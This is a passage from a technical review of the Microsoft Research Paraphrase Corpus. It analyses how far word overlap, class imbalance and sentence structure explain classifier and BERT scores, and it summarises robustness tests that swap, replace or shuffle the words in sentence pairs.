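| BERT | 85.4 | 89.3 | 92 | 73 |
| BigBird | 88.2 | 91.1 | 91 | 83 |

BERT and BigBird both beat the crowdworkers, and almost all of the difference is in the non-paraphrase pairs. The workers accepted about 39% of these as paraphrases, compared with 27% for BERT and 17% for BigBird. People given brief instructions also seem to lean toward accepting MRPC pairs as paraphrases, so low recall on non-paraphrases is not enough to show that a model is ignoring meaning.

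BERT probably scored above the crowdworkers because it had learned the raters' conventions more closely, so these scores do not show that it understood the sentences better. The models had about 3,700 labelled pairs to learn how much extra information MRPC's raters tolerated, while the workers had 20. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its accuracy was 78.5%, and with 500 it was 74.0%, both below the human score. A model could match the raters more closely by learning which differences matter or how much word overlap usually goes with a "paraphrase" label, and the score does not show which it learned.

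Nangia and Bowman also found that, on pairs where all five workers gave the same answer, the workers were right 90.2% of the time and BERT 88.9%. They took the workers' larger improvement as evidence that imprecise guidelines had lowered the human score. This is reasonable, but selecting pairs on which people agree favours people over BERT. With at most 500 pairs, the 1.3-point lead is also weak evidence that the workers were better than BERT.

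Even when all five workers agreed with each other, they contradicted MRPC's label about one time in ten. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the workers, who were not experts. Others may be pairs that most readers would label differently from the original raters, and a model is scored as correct on such a pair only if it matches the label the workers rejected.

### Which differences the labels depend on

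*On Paraphrase Identification Corpora* (Rus, Banjade and Lintean, 2014) reviewed a decade of paraphrase datasets and recommended that future ones cover a wider range of linguistic phenomena. *ETPC* (Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó, 2018) gives the most detailed account of what MRPC covers. Expert linguists marked the individual changes between the two sentences of each pair, using 27 types such as spelling changes, synonyms and switches between active and passive. They built on an earlier annotation of the 3,900 paraphrase pairs, which the University of Barcelona distributes as MSRP-A.

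For the non-paraphrase pairs, the linguists also marked the changes they thought caused the difference in meaning. A pair can have more than one such change.

| Change responsible for the different meaning | Share of non-paraphrase pairs |
|---|---|
| Added or deleted information | 65.5% |
| A different name, date or quantity | 22.5% |
| A word replaced by one that is similar only in context | 15.5% |
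| Sentences too different to single out a change | 13.7% |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 4.4% |

Added or deleted information is also the most common change in the paraphrase pairs, making up 26% of all the changes marked. Whether a pair counts as a paraphrase often depends on how much the extra information matters. Word overlap has a legitimate connection to the labels because adding information usually lowers the share of words that the sentences have in common. But overlap measures only how much was added, and a short phrase that introduces a new claim can change the meaning more than a long description of someone's job.

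Grammar has much less to do with the labels. Only a few pairs differed in meaning because of a switch between active and passive or an added or removed negation. The filters had already removed pairs that differed only by a small change, such as an added "not".

The annotation cannot be used to check whether the original labels were right, because the linguists took them as given. They looked for changes of meaning only in the non-paraphrase pairs, so they would not have marked the conflicting prices in the PG&E pair. They also worked from the restored text. In one non-paraphrase pair, the Canadian dollar "continued to slip" on Friday in one sentence and was "on the rise again" on Thursday in the other. The linguists marked both the direction and the day as important differences, but the original raters would have seen the same tag for both days. Some of the names and quantities in the table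 may therefore not have influenced the labels.

### What systems get wrong

Kovatchev, Martí and colleagues (2019), in *A Qualitative Evaluation Framework for Paraphrase Identification*, used these annotations to compare 11 systems. They trained each system on the usual labels, then measured its accuracy on the test pairs that contained each type of change. The table shows results for a simple classifier that ignores word order, the best of the older supervised systems, and BERT.

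| Pairs that contain | Bag of words | Best older system | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change (full test set) | 68% | 76% | 84% |
| Added or deleted information | 64% | 70% | 82% |
| A different name, date or quantity | 67% | 73% | 80% |
| Ellipsis (words left out but understood) | 65% | 64% | 81% |
| Negation switching | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Spelling changes | 85% | 88% | 94% |
| Punctuation changes | 87% | 87% | 93% |

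Across all the systems, negation switching, added or deleted information, ellipsis and changed names were among the hardest types. Words with opposite meanings that depend on context were also hard, though results for them varied widely. The negation result is weak evidence, since every system scored 33%, 67% or 100%, which suggests there were only three such pairs.

The low scores on added information and changed names are more informative, because these are the main differences between MRPC's paraphrases and non-paraphrases. The labels are also least predictable for these differences, because raters had no fixed limit on extra information and could not see some of the names and quantities that the systems received. A system can misclassify these pairs either because it fails to detect a difference or because it detects one that the raters did not count.

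The mix of labels in each group of pairs also affects these scores. Spelling changes make up 2.9% of the changes in paraphrase pairs but 1.3% of the meaning-preserving changes in a sample of non-paraphrase pairs. A system that labels too many pairs as paraphrases will do well on a group that contains mostly paraphrases, even if it does not use spelling information. Kovatchev and colleagues found only weak correlations between the types and considered their distributions in the two classes very similar, but they did not report recall separately for each class within each group. Without those figures, it is unclear how much of the variation in scores comes from the linguistic changes.

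They also concluded that MRPC is biased towards word overlap, because two simple systems based on overlap were competitive. The bag-of-words system is weak evidence for this, since its accuracy of 68% is only slightly above the constant baseline's and its F1 of 79.0 is slightly below. The other system, which used scores designed to judge machine translations, reached 74% accuracy and supports the claim better.

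Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, argues that a yes-or-no label does not show which linguistic changes preserve meaning, and that context can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can convey the same thing when both refer to the same animal, but disliking chihuahuas does not imply disliking dogs. Wahle found that models trained on types of paraphrase identified duplicate questions on Quora better than models trained on yes-or-no labels. In MRPC, paraphrase-type labels could mark "the stock" and "PG&E Corp. shares" as equivalent while recording that the two prices conflict.

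## How far word overlap alone predicts the labels

A program that only compares the words in two sentences can reproduce many of MRPC's labels, although the raters accepted some pairs with few words in common and rejected others that share most of their words. Measurements of the corpus show how closely overlap is related to the labels, and simple classifiers show how accurately overlap alone predicts them.

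### How alike the sentences are

Weeds, Weir and Keller (2005), in *The Distributional Similarity of Sub-Parses*, wanted phrases that mean the same thing without using similar words, such as a phone that "needs charging" and one whose "battery is low". They looked at MRPC first but found its paraphrase pairs too alike, with a mean word overlap of 0.70 in the training set and a minimum of 0.3, counting only identical word forms. They then turned to a textual entailment dataset, where the task is to decide whether one text follows from another. The mean overlap there was 0.39 and the minimum was 0.

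Part of this contrast may come from sentence length. Finch, Hwang and Sumita (2005) measured both datasets in *Using Machine Translation Evaluation Techniques to Determine Sentence-level Semantic Equivalence*. In MRPC, the first and second sentences both average 21.6 words, and turning one into the other takes 11.3 word edits on average. In the entailment data, one text averages 27.8 words and the other 11.6, with an average of 22 edits between them. A 12-word sentence cannot contain much more than 40% of a 28-word text, so the overlap score for entailment pairs depends heavily on which length it is divided by. Weeds and colleagues do not say which they used.

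Liu and Soh measured wording and word order separately. Their lexical deviation is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences' words in dictionary form. Their word position deviation is the average difference between a shared word's positions in the two sentences, where 0 is the first word of a sentence and 1 is the last. If a word is repeated, they compare each occurrence with the nearest one in the other sentence.

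One of their examples pairs "Yesterday, Bob met Tom at the store" with "Tom met Bob yesterday while they were at the store". The second sentence contains all seven words of the first and adds three, so the lexical deviation is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. The shared words move as follows:

| Word | Position in the first sentence | Position in the second sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yesterday | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
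| Bob | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| met | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Tom | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| at | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| the | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| store | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The average difference is 0.18, so the word position deviation is also 0.18. Neither metric depends on meaning. "The lawyer saved the author" has a word position deviation of 0.41 from its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and 0.38 from "The author saved the lawyer", which has a different meaning.

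Liu and Soh compared MRPC with PAWS, a later dataset with many pairs made by swapping words. MRPC has high lexical deviation, while PAWS has almost none. Word position deviation is fairly low in both, though somewhat higher in MRPC. MRPC therefore looks varied compared with PAWS, even though it looks repetitive compared with the entailment data. The low word position deviation somewhat supports Chen and colleagues' description of MRPC's pairs as syntactically similar, although a word's position is only a rough guide to its grammatical role.

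### Overlap in paraphrases and non-paraphrases

Overlap can predict the labels only if it differs between the two classes. Peinelt, Liakata and Nguyen (2019), in *Aiming beyond the Obvious*, checked this in six datasets, including MRPC. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how differently two sentences use words. It is 0 when both use the same words equally often and rises as they share fewer. (Jaccard similarity gave consistent results.) They then split each dataset at its median divergence.

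Pairs counted as "obvious" if they were paraphrases with low divergence or non-paraphrases with high divergence. The other pairs were "non-obvious", because judging them by shared words would give the wrong label.

| All 5,801 pairs in MRPC | Low divergence | High divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pairs | 2,398 (obvious) | 1,502 (non-obvious) |
| Non-paraphrase pairs | 503 (non-obvious) | 1,398 (obvious) |
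| Share of paraphrases | 83% | 52% |

Paraphrases and non-paraphrases clearly differ in divergence, and Peinelt and colleagues concluded that the differences give direct clues to the label. But a rule that labels the low-divergence half as paraphrases and the rest as non-paraphrases would be right on only 65.4% of the pairs, while always answering "paraphrase" is right on 67.2% of the whole corpus. The rule does worse because even the high-divergence half contains slightly more paraphrases than non-paraphrases.

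Accuracy understates how well the word-overlap rule predicts the labels. The rule's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.33, compared with 0 for a baseline that always predicts the same label, so shared words correlate moderately with the labels.

The non-obvious pairs may also have less reliable labels. Peinelt and colleagues labelled 100 pairs of Quora questions themselves, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on obvious paraphrases and 0.39 on obvious non-paraphrases, but only 0.09 on each non-obvious group. Those two groups had just 15 and 16 pairs, and nobody did the same test on MRPC. If MRPC is similar, some of the errors overlap-based models make on its hardest pairs are disagreements with doubtful labels.

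### Rules with a fixed threshold

The simplest surface classifier computes one similarity score and labels a pair a paraphrase if the score is above a fixed threshold, with no training on the labels. One such score is cosine similarity, which compares two sentences' word counts and is 0 when they share no words and 1 when the counts are proportional. Mihalcea, Corley and Strapparava (2006), in *Corpus-based and Knowledge-based Measures of Text Semantic Similarity*, used it with a threshold of 0.5 and TF-IDF weighting, which gives rare words more weight. Their accuracy on the MRPC test set was 65.4%, slightly below the constant baseline's 66.5%. Chen and colleagues' bag-of-words model also used cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.5, but counted two-word runs as well as single words, and reached 68.1%.

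Mihalcea and colleagues then added word meanings. Their program matched each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other, using WordNet or statistics about which words occur together, so "lawyer" could match "attorney". Averaging eight such measures gave 70.3% accuracy. About 14,500 of the roughly 18,000 word matches in the corpus were between identical words, so even this method depended mainly on overlap.

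Counting similar words as matches also caused new mistakes. In one non-paraphrase pair, the first sentence describes a man trapped in rapids about 250 feet from the shore, and the second places him at the edge of the falls. Most of the meaning-based measures labeled this pair a paraphrase, while plain cosine similarity correctly rejected it.

### What training adds

Word overlap predicts the labels better when a classifier learns the threshold. Finch and colleagues trained SVMs on scores designed to judge machine translations against a human reference. The simplest of these, BLEU1, is the share of one sentence's words that also occur in the other. They averaged it over both directions, and an SVM that used only this average labeled 73.2% of the test pairs correctly.

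This SVM's published precision and recall imply that it rejected only about 308 of the 1,725 pairs, about 212 of which were non-paraphrases. It had probably learned to reject the pairs with the least overlap and accept the rest. This also explains why splitting the corpus at the median overlap works badly, because the useful threshold is much lower.

Combining several overlap measures adds a little accuracy. Das and Smith trained a logistic regression model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, on 18 measures of n-gram overlap. For runs of one, two and three words, they computed the overlap as a share of each sentence and the harmonic mean of the two shares, then repeated these nine measures using the words' dictionary forms. This model reached 75.36% accuracy. Their reimplementation of Wan and colleagues' SVM, which also uses sentence length and dependency overlap,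 reached 75.42%, a difference of one pair out of the 1,725 in the test set.

Madnani, Tetreault and Chodorow (2012), in *Re-examining Machine Translation Metrics for Paraphrase Identification*, tested eight translation metrics. Individually, the metrics scored between 67.2% and 74.3%. Combining all eight gave 77.4%, the best result on MRPC at the time. The strongest single metric, TERp, counts the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, but also recognises synonyms and known paraphrases of short phrases. This means it is not purely a surface feature, although it does not represent the meaning of the whole sentence.

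The same eight metrics reached 92.3% on a second dataset, in which people had deliberately reworded passages from books. Madnani and colleagues took the non-paraphrases from elsewhere in the same books, requiring only that the two sentences share at least four content words. They thought these pairs were probably too easy to reject. Overlap predicts the MRPC labels much less well, as one would expect, since the non-paraphrases in MRPC had all passed a classifier that relied largely on shared words.

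The best early result came from considering which words the sentences share as well as how many. *Discriminative Improvements to Distributional Sentence Similarity* (Ji and Eisenstein, 2013) gave each word a weight based on how much more often paraphrases share it than non-paraphrases do. In the training set, when one sentence of a pair contains "not", the other also contains it 66% of the time if the pair is a paraphrase and 31% if it isn't. For "then" the figures are 33% and 32%, so sharing it is almost no evidence of a paraphrase.

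Ji and Eisenstein applied the same method to two-word sequences and dependency links, compressed each sentence's weighted features into 400 numbers, and trained an SVM on the sums and differences of the two sentences' numbers. The SVM reached 79.8% accuracy, or 80.4% with ten of Wan and colleagues' overlap and length features added. They had used the test sentences, without their labels, to work out how to compress the features. With only the training sentences, accuracy with the added features was 79.9%.

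Whether this model relies on a shortcut is debatable. Detecting that only one sentence contains "not" is part of judging whether the two sentences mean the same thing. But the sums also encode which words appear in the pair as a whole, so the SVM could learn that stories on certain subjects are more often paraphrases, which would be a different kind of shortcut.

When Finch and colleagues repeated their experiments on ten divisions of the corpus, the 95% confidence intervals were about one point either way. A gap of a few points between the weakest and strongest classifiers is therefore probably real, but closely matched ones could rank differently on another test set.

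### Word order and syntax add little

Finch and colleagues found that measures reflecting word order predicted MRPC's labels less accurately than a plain count of shared words. Accuracy fell from 73.2% with single words to 71.0% when the score also included two-word runs, 68.9% with three-word runs and 67.9% with four-word runs. They suggested that the paraphrases' varied grammar breaks up the longer runs. If similar sentence structure were a strong shortcut in MRPC, including longer runs should have raised accuracy.

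The formula is partly responsible for this drop. BLEU multiplies the shares for the different lengths, so a pair with no four-word run in common scores 0, however many words it shares. A related score, NIST, adds the shares instead, and its accuracy fell only from 72.4% with single words to 70.8% with runs of up to five. Longer runs did not improve accuracy with either score. An edit distance that depends on word order was also less accurate (68.3%) than a version that ignores order (71.9%). The corpus filters may have contributed to this result by removing pairs with few edits between them.

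Dependency overlap adds almost nothing to n-gram overlap. Wan and colleagues trained one classifier on each and compared their answers on 3,960 training pairs. The classifiers disagreed on only 184 (less than 5%). Both labeled the same 654 of the 1,275 non-paraphrases as paraphrases, even though they had been trained on the correct labels for these pairs. One common problem was a long name in both sentences. In one pair, both sentences mention the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, but one gives the date of the issue and the other gives the number of patients in a study.

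Das and Smith's more sophisticated syntactic model aligns the words in two parse trees and estimates whether a paraphrase or a non-paraphrase is more likely to produce that alignment. It reached 73.3% accuracy with all its features, and the best version, which could not align certain distant words, reached 73.9%. When they removed the component that compares word meanings through WordNet, accuracy dropped to 68.6%, close to the constant baseline. When they removed the WordNet relations one at a time, losing the relation for identical words lowered accuracy the most, while losing others, such as synonyms, made little difference. The syntactic model therefore also depends heavily on shared words.

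They then combined the n-gram and syntactic models in a "product of experts", which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the n-gram model gives a pair a 70% chance of being a paraphrase and the syntactic model gives it 20%, the products are 0.14 for "paraphrase" and 0.24 for "non-paraphrase", so the combined chance is 37%. A model that is very confident can therefore largely override the other. The combination reached 76.06% accuracy, classifying 12 more test pairs correctly than the n-gram model alone. It was significantly better than the syntactic model but not than the SVM.

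The syntactic model captured some information that the n-gram model missed. Das and Smith calculated that at least one of these two models was right on 83.2% of the test pairs. At least one of the n-gram model and the SVM, which make more similar mistakes, was right on 80.2%. But the published figures imply that about 236 of the 578 non-paraphrases were accepted by both the n-gram and syntactic models.

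These results suggest that a model trained on MRPC would gain little accuracy from treating similar structure as a sign of paraphrase, because shared words predict the labels better and the two usually occur together. The model could still learn to use structure, since a model can learn a weak cue along with a strong one.

### Recall on each class

Most of these papers do not report recall on non-paraphrases, but it can be calculated from the scores they do report. Das and Smith's n-gram model has a recall of 87.44% on the 1,147 paraphrases, so it labelled about 1,003 of them correctly. Its precision of 78.12% means it accepted about 1,003 / 0.7812 = 1,284 pairs. The other 281 must be non-paraphrases, so it correctly rejected 297 of the 578 non-paraphrases, or 51%. These counts give an accuracy of (1,003 + 297) / 1,725 = 75.36%, which matches the published figure.

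When a paper reports only accuracy and F1, we can calculate the number of true positives as F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)), where E is the number of errors implied by the accuracy. Chen and colleagues' BERT model has an accuracy of 83.65% and an F1 of 87.97%, which gives 282 errors and 0.8797 × 282 / (2 × 0.1203), or about 1,031, true positives. This assumes that they used the standard test set of 1,725 pairs. Their accuracies are consistent with that, since 83.65% is 1,443 of 1,725 and their bag-of-words model's 68.12% is 1,175 of 1,725.

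All recall figures below except the constant baseline's are derived in these ways. Rounding in the published scores could change some of them by about a point.

| | Accuracy | Recall on paraphrases | Recall on non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 66.5 | 100 | 0 |
| **Fixed threshold** | | | |
| Cosine with TF-IDF (Mihalcea and colleagues) | 65.4 | 80 | 37 |
| Bag of words (Chen and colleagues) | 68.1 | 93 | 19 |
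| Word meanings (Mihalcea and colleagues) | 70.3 | 98 | 16 |
| **Trained** | | | |
| Word overlap only (Finch and colleagues) | 73.2 | 92 | 37 |
| Syntactic model (Das and Smith) | 73.9 | 91 | 39 |
| 18 n-gram features (Das and Smith) | 75.4 | 87 | 51 |
| N-grams, length and dependencies (Das and Smith) | 75.4 | 90 | 46 |
| Product of experts (Das and Smith) | 76.1 | 86 | 56 |
| Eight translation metrics (Madnani and colleagues) | 77.4 | 90 | 53 |
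| Weighted words and overlap (Ji and Eisenstein) | 80.4 | 90 | 61 |
| BERT (Chen and colleagues) | 83.7 | 90 | 71 |

Every trained model labels roughly 90% of the paraphrases correctly. BERT improves on word overlap almost entirely on the non-paraphrases, where recall rises from 37% to 71%. BERT still labels too many pairs as paraphrases, which fits Chen and colleagues' remark about skewed decisions, but it is much less skewed than the surface classifiers.

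Many of the non-paraphrases that surface classifiers accept are similar in their least important parts. Madnani and colleagues inspected 100 pairs that all their systems had misclassified and put "misleading lexical overlap" first in their list of the main causes. In one example, both sentences identify Gyorgy Heizler as the head of the local disaster unit, and most of the words they share describe him. In one sentence he gives the number of passengers on a coach, and in the other he says that the coach's driver ignored red stop lights.

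### What these baselines show about stronger models

The surface classifiers show that word overlap partly predicts MRPC's labels. The 18 n-gram features alone give about half of BERT's improvement over the constant baseline (8.9 of 17.2 points), and Ji and Eisenstein's model gives about four-fifths. A system can reach 80% accuracy with no representation of who did what to whom beyond pairs of linked words, so a high score on MRPC is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

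These results do not show that BERT uses overlap, because a model that understood both sentences perfectly would also agree with the overlap classifier on most pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger's experiments on natural language inference are a reason for the same caution.

The recall figures show that BERT is not applying the n-gram rule. It correctly rejects about 412 non-paraphrases and the n-gram model about 297, so BERT gets at least 115 right that the n-gram model gets wrong. Comparing the two models' accuracy cannot show whether BERT combines overlap with other information or uses little overlap at all.

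### Class imbalance as another cause of the skew

The low recall on non-paraphrases seems to come from relying too much on shared words, but it could also arise because most pairs are labeled paraphrases, which makes "paraphrase" the safer answer when the evidence is unclear.

Peinelt and colleagues' split of the corpus shows how large this effect can be. Both halves contain more paraphrases than non-paraphrases, so the best strategy for a classifier given only which half a pair is in is to accept every pair, which gives a recall of 0 on non-paraphrases. With the same feature but equal class weights, the best strategy would be to reject the high-divergence half. This would reverse the skew, giving a recall of 61% on paraphrases and 74% on non-paraphrases.

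An experiment by Finch and colleagues supports the same conclusion. To study the effect of sentence length, they divided MRPC into pairs with similar lengths and pairs with less similar lengths. They selected equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases from each group, for both training and testing, so always predicting the same label gives 50% accuracy.

| | Similar lengths | Less similar lengths |
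|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| All features | 76.5% | 73.5% |

When the two classes are the same size, accuracy is the average of their recalls. For word overlap, this average is 64% on the ordinary test set, lower than on either balanced set. Finch and colleagues do not give recall by class, but an average of 76.7% means that recall on non-paraphrases was at least 53%, compared with 37% on the ordinary test set. Grouping pairs by length may explain some of the improvement, and each balanced test set has only 438 pairs, so the standard error is about two points. Still, word overlap is clearly informative even when paraphrases are not the majority, and that majority probably causes much of the skew toward accepting pairs as paraphrases.

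Imbalanced training labels do not always skew recall, however. Wan and colleagues added features that gave more weight to dependencies near the top of the parse tree, which usually involve the main verb and its subject. They trained on the usual mix of labels, but recall was almost equal, at 72% on paraphrases and 71% on non-paraphrases. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.0%, but the MCC stayed at about 0.4, so the new classifier distinguished the classes about as well as before and labelled more pairs as non-paraphrases.

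Wan and colleagues credited the weighted dependencies for the change, but putting back word overlap between dictionary forms could have caused some of it. Their earlier best version had left out those features, and they call this version "All Features". A classifier that used only overlap between dictionary forms had a recall of 56% on non-paraphrases, against 39% for one that used the original word forms.

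The fixed-threshold rules are skewed towards accepting pairs because MRPC's pairs have similar wording and the threshold is arbitrary. Class imbalance cannot explain this skew, because the rules did not learn from the labels. Chen and colleagues' bag-of-words model, with a threshold of 0.5, accepts 81% of non-paraphrases. Mihalcea and colleagues' TF-IDF version accepts 63% at the same threshold, because giving common words less weight lowers the scores.

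One could test whether a trained model such as BERT relies on shared words by calculating its recall separately for non-paraphrases with low and high divergence. A general preference for "paraphrase" should cause mistakes in both groups, while reliance on shared words should cause them mainly in the low-divergence group. Peinelt and colleagues did this for systems that matched questions on an online forum. KeLP, one of the better systems, correctly rejected 83% of the obvious non-paraphrases but only 43% of the non-obvious ones. They could not do the same for MRPC because they had no files of individual predictions for it. Even if a model made most of its mistakes in the low-divergence group, reliance on shared words may not be the cause, since two sentences with nearly the same words often differ in a subtle way that any model would find hard to detect.

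## Tests that change the wording or order of the pairs

Researchers have altered MRPC pairs in several ways to test whether a trained model's answers change when the meaning requires it. Some alterations expose reliance on word overlap better than others. The table compares the correct answer after each alteration with the answer from a rule that only counts shared words.

| Change | Right answer | Overlap rule's answer |
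|---|---|---|
| Swap the positions of the two sentences | Same as before | Same as before |
| Pair a sentence with itself | Paraphrase | Paraphrase |
| Replace a shared word with the same new word in both sentences | Usually the same as before | Same as before |
| Swap two nouns in one sentence of a paraphrase pair | Often non-paraphrase | Same as before |
| Shuffle all the words in one sentence | None, because it is no longer a sentence | Same as before |

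Only the noun swap makes the overlap rule give a wrong answer. A model that fails one of the first three tests must be using something besides the number of shared words.

### Swapping the sentences and pairing a sentence with itself

BERT takes two sentences as a single sequence with a marker between them, so its calculations depend on their order, even though the order does not affect whether they mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues trained BERT separately on MRPC, on question pairs from Quora, and on pairs of tweets that link to the same web page, then ran several checks on each version.

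| | MRPC | Quora | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when the sentences swap places | 8.46% | 3.70% | 7.08% |
| Identical pairs rejected | 0% | 2.40% | 0% |
| Paraphrase pairs that score above an identical pair | 4.18% | 30.51% | 1.76% |
| Non-paraphrase pairs that score above an identical pair | 0% | 0.97% | 0.03% |

On MRPC, 8.46% is 146 of the 1,725 test pairs, and BERT must be wrong about each of these in one of the two orders. That is a lot compared with the 282 errors it made in the original order. Word overlap is unlikely to be the cause, because the sentences in a pair share the same words in either order.

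A shortage of training data may partly explain why answers change when the sentences are swapped. The rate of changed answers was highest for MRPC, with about 4,000 training pairs, lower for Twitter, with 42,000, and lowest for Quora, with about 400,000 pairs in all. Chen and colleagues suggest that joining the sentences into one sequence makes BERT more likely to learn paraphrase as a one-way relation. When they trained BERT on both orders of every Quora pair, the rate fell by about half.

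BERT's perfect record on identical MRPC pairs is less reassuring than it looks, since the overlap rule would have the same record. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that many MRPC pairs "look quite alike", which teaches the model to recognise small differences. One of their results supports this. When they added pairs with very high word overlap to the Quora training data, BERT's rejections of identical pairs fell from 2.40% to 0.54%. (They also got the rate down to zero by adding identical pairs, but that trained the model on the test itself.)

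The Twitter result suggests that BERT can learn to accept identical pairs without training on similar-looking ones. Chen and colleagues' bag-of-words model finds 93% of MRPC's paraphrases, but its published Twitter scores imply that it finds fewer than half of the paraphrases there at the same threshold, so the Twitter paraphrases look much less alike. BERT still accepted every identical pair of tweets. Chen and colleagues instead explain this result by noting that many sentences recur in the Twitter data, while most MRPC sentences appear only once.

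For the last two rows of the table, Chen and colleagues compared BERT's score for each labelled pair with its score for one of the sentences paired with itself. The overlap rule would never score another pair higher than an identical one. BERT did so for 4.18% of MRPC's paraphrase pairs, but by an average of only 0.12 points, against 5.09 on Quora. They also warn that under some definitions a paraphrase has to use different wording, in which case an identical pair should not rank first.

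### Replacing words that both sentences share

Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, changed both sentences at once. If two sentences about the purpose of life are paraphrases, they should remain paraphrases when "purpose" and "life" become "measure" and "value" in both. Their program searches for replacements that make a particular model fail:

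1. It starts with a paraphrase pair from the test set. For a non-paraphrase pair, it takes one sentence from each of two different pairs, so the sentences are normally unrelated.
2. It finds positions where it can change words. In a paraphrase pair, these are words that both sentences contain, apart from very common ones such as "the". In an unrelated pair, they are any two nouns, two verbs or two adjectives, one from each sentence.
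3. It blanks out each pair of positions in turn and keeps the 50 versions that most reduce the model's score for the correct label.
4. It fills both blanks with the same new word. A separate BERT model supplies 50 candidates that fit both sentences, ranked by the word's probability in one sentence multiplied by its probability in the other.
5. If the model now gives the wrong answer, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the 50 most damaging versions and repeats the process, up to ten times.

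In one MRPC example, two sentences describe a spacecraft that will blast off from a launching site in the Gobi Desert. After the changes, both describe a match that will kick off from a "long day in the hot summer". The new sentences are odd but still mean much the same thing as each other, yet BERT's prediction changed from "paraphrase" to "non-paraphrase".

Shi and Huang tested BERT and two older neural networks, BiMPM and DIIN, on 1,000 pairs, half of them paraphrases. They then retrained each model on data in which about 10% of the examples were modified pairs, a method they call adversarial training. The last two columns show recall on MRPC's unmodified non-paraphrases.

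| | Accuracy before changes | Accuracy after changes | After changes, with adversarial training | Recall on non-paraphrases, normal training | Recall on non-paraphrases, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | 92.3 | 1.7 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 26.3 |
| DIIN | 95.2 | 24.3 | 63.7 | 49.5 | 58.0 |
| BERT | 97.0 | 23.8 | 87.0 | 66.4 | 55.2 |

BERT's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 45.6% on paraphrases and from 100% to 2.0% on unrelated pairs. The lower figures are worst cases, because the program can try 2,500 word choices in each round. An accuracy of 23.8% means it found no change that caused an error for 23.8% of the pairs. Shi and Huang do not report how often BERT fails with random replacements, which would be a better guide to ordinary use.

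The changes also altered the correct label of some pairs. Shi and Huang showed crowdworkers 100 modified MRPC pairs that BERT had got wrong, with three workers judging each pair. The majority answer matched the intended label for 94% of the paraphrases and 82% of the unrelated pairs. If only those cases count as failures, BERT still fails on about 51% of the paraphrases and 80% of the unrelated pairs.

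The paraphrase results are evidence against a pure overlap rule. Replacing a shared word with the same new word in both sentences leaves the overlap unchanged, yet BERT's answer changed for about half of the pairs. BERT must therefore also be using the particular words that the sentences contain.

BERT accepts unrelated pairs after the program adds shared words to them, which at first suggests that it relies on overlap. Shi and Huang conclude that shared words distract the model from differences elsewhere in the sentences. But the resulting overlap can be very low. In one example, delegates approve a "loss" with no "surprise" in the first sentence, and a man who pleaded guilty expresses regret and "surprise" for his "loss" in the second. The sentences share only those two words, out of 14 in the second sentence, and MRPC's filters required at least three. A threshold on overlap would easily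 reject this pair. BERT seems to have responded to particular shared words, in a kind of pair that MRPC's training data does not contain.

Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy on modified pairs to 87.0%, but it lowered its recall on MRPC's real non-paraphrases from 66.4% to 55.2%, a loss of about 65 pairs. Shi and Huang describe the effect on the original data as small because overall accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 81.9%. The drop in recall is more important for judging whether BERT's decisions are skewed. The non-paraphrases in the extra training came from unrelated pairs, so they gave BERT no new examples of non-paraphrases that describe the same event with different facts.

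### Shuffling the words

Shuffling a sentence keeps all its words but destroys its grammar. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, altered one sentence in each pair of MRPC's validation set. They tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training method. RoBERTa was right on 89.5% of the unaltered pairs. Agreement in the table below is the share of pairs for which its answer stayed the same after the alteration.

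| Change to one sentence | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Words sorted alphabetically | 81.1% |
| Words shuffled, with no two neighbours left together | 80.4% |
| Words in reverse order | 77.9% |
| Least important half of the words removed | 76.7% |
| Least important half replaced by random words | 56.6% |

Gupta and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the agreement they expect from random answers. A more suitable baseline is about 68%, because 279 of the 408 validation pairs are paraphrases and a model could get roughly that much agreement by answering "paraphrase" to every altered pair. Compared with 68%, 80.4% is not especially high. At 80.4% agreement, accuracy would fall from 89.5% to about 74% if right and wrong answers were equally likely to change.

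Shuffling and replacing words both produce nonsense, but replacing even the less important half of the words changed far more of RoBERTa's answers on MRPC than shuffling all of them. The model's answers therefore depend more on which words are present than on their order.

When the second sentence was an alphabetically sorted copy of the first, RoBERTa labeled 96.8% of the pairs as paraphrases. When one text was a single word copied from the other, it labeled all of them as paraphrases. A word-overlap rule would accept these single-word pairs only if it divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text. Training on MRPC may encourage a similar rule, since many of its paraphrase pairs have extra information in one sentence. MRPC also has no pairs with such different lengths, so its training examples don't show that a large difference in length matters.

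*Out of Order* reports a similar experiment that avoids the problem of unequal classes. The researchers kept only validation pairs that a model had classified correctly, with equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases (202 pairs in total for RoBERTa). They then shuffled the first sentence of each pair. Averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a lighter variant of BERT), 83.9% of the answers stayed the same after a full shuffle, and 89.4% did after a shuffle that kept three-word runs together. In one pair, RoBERTa still classified "event any is one decision based on My today not" as a paraphrase of a governor's statement about his decision, with 98% confidence.

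These averages include non-paraphrases, for which keeping the same answer is reasonable. Even if all the changed answers were on paraphrases, the models still accepted at least 68% of those pairs after shuffling.

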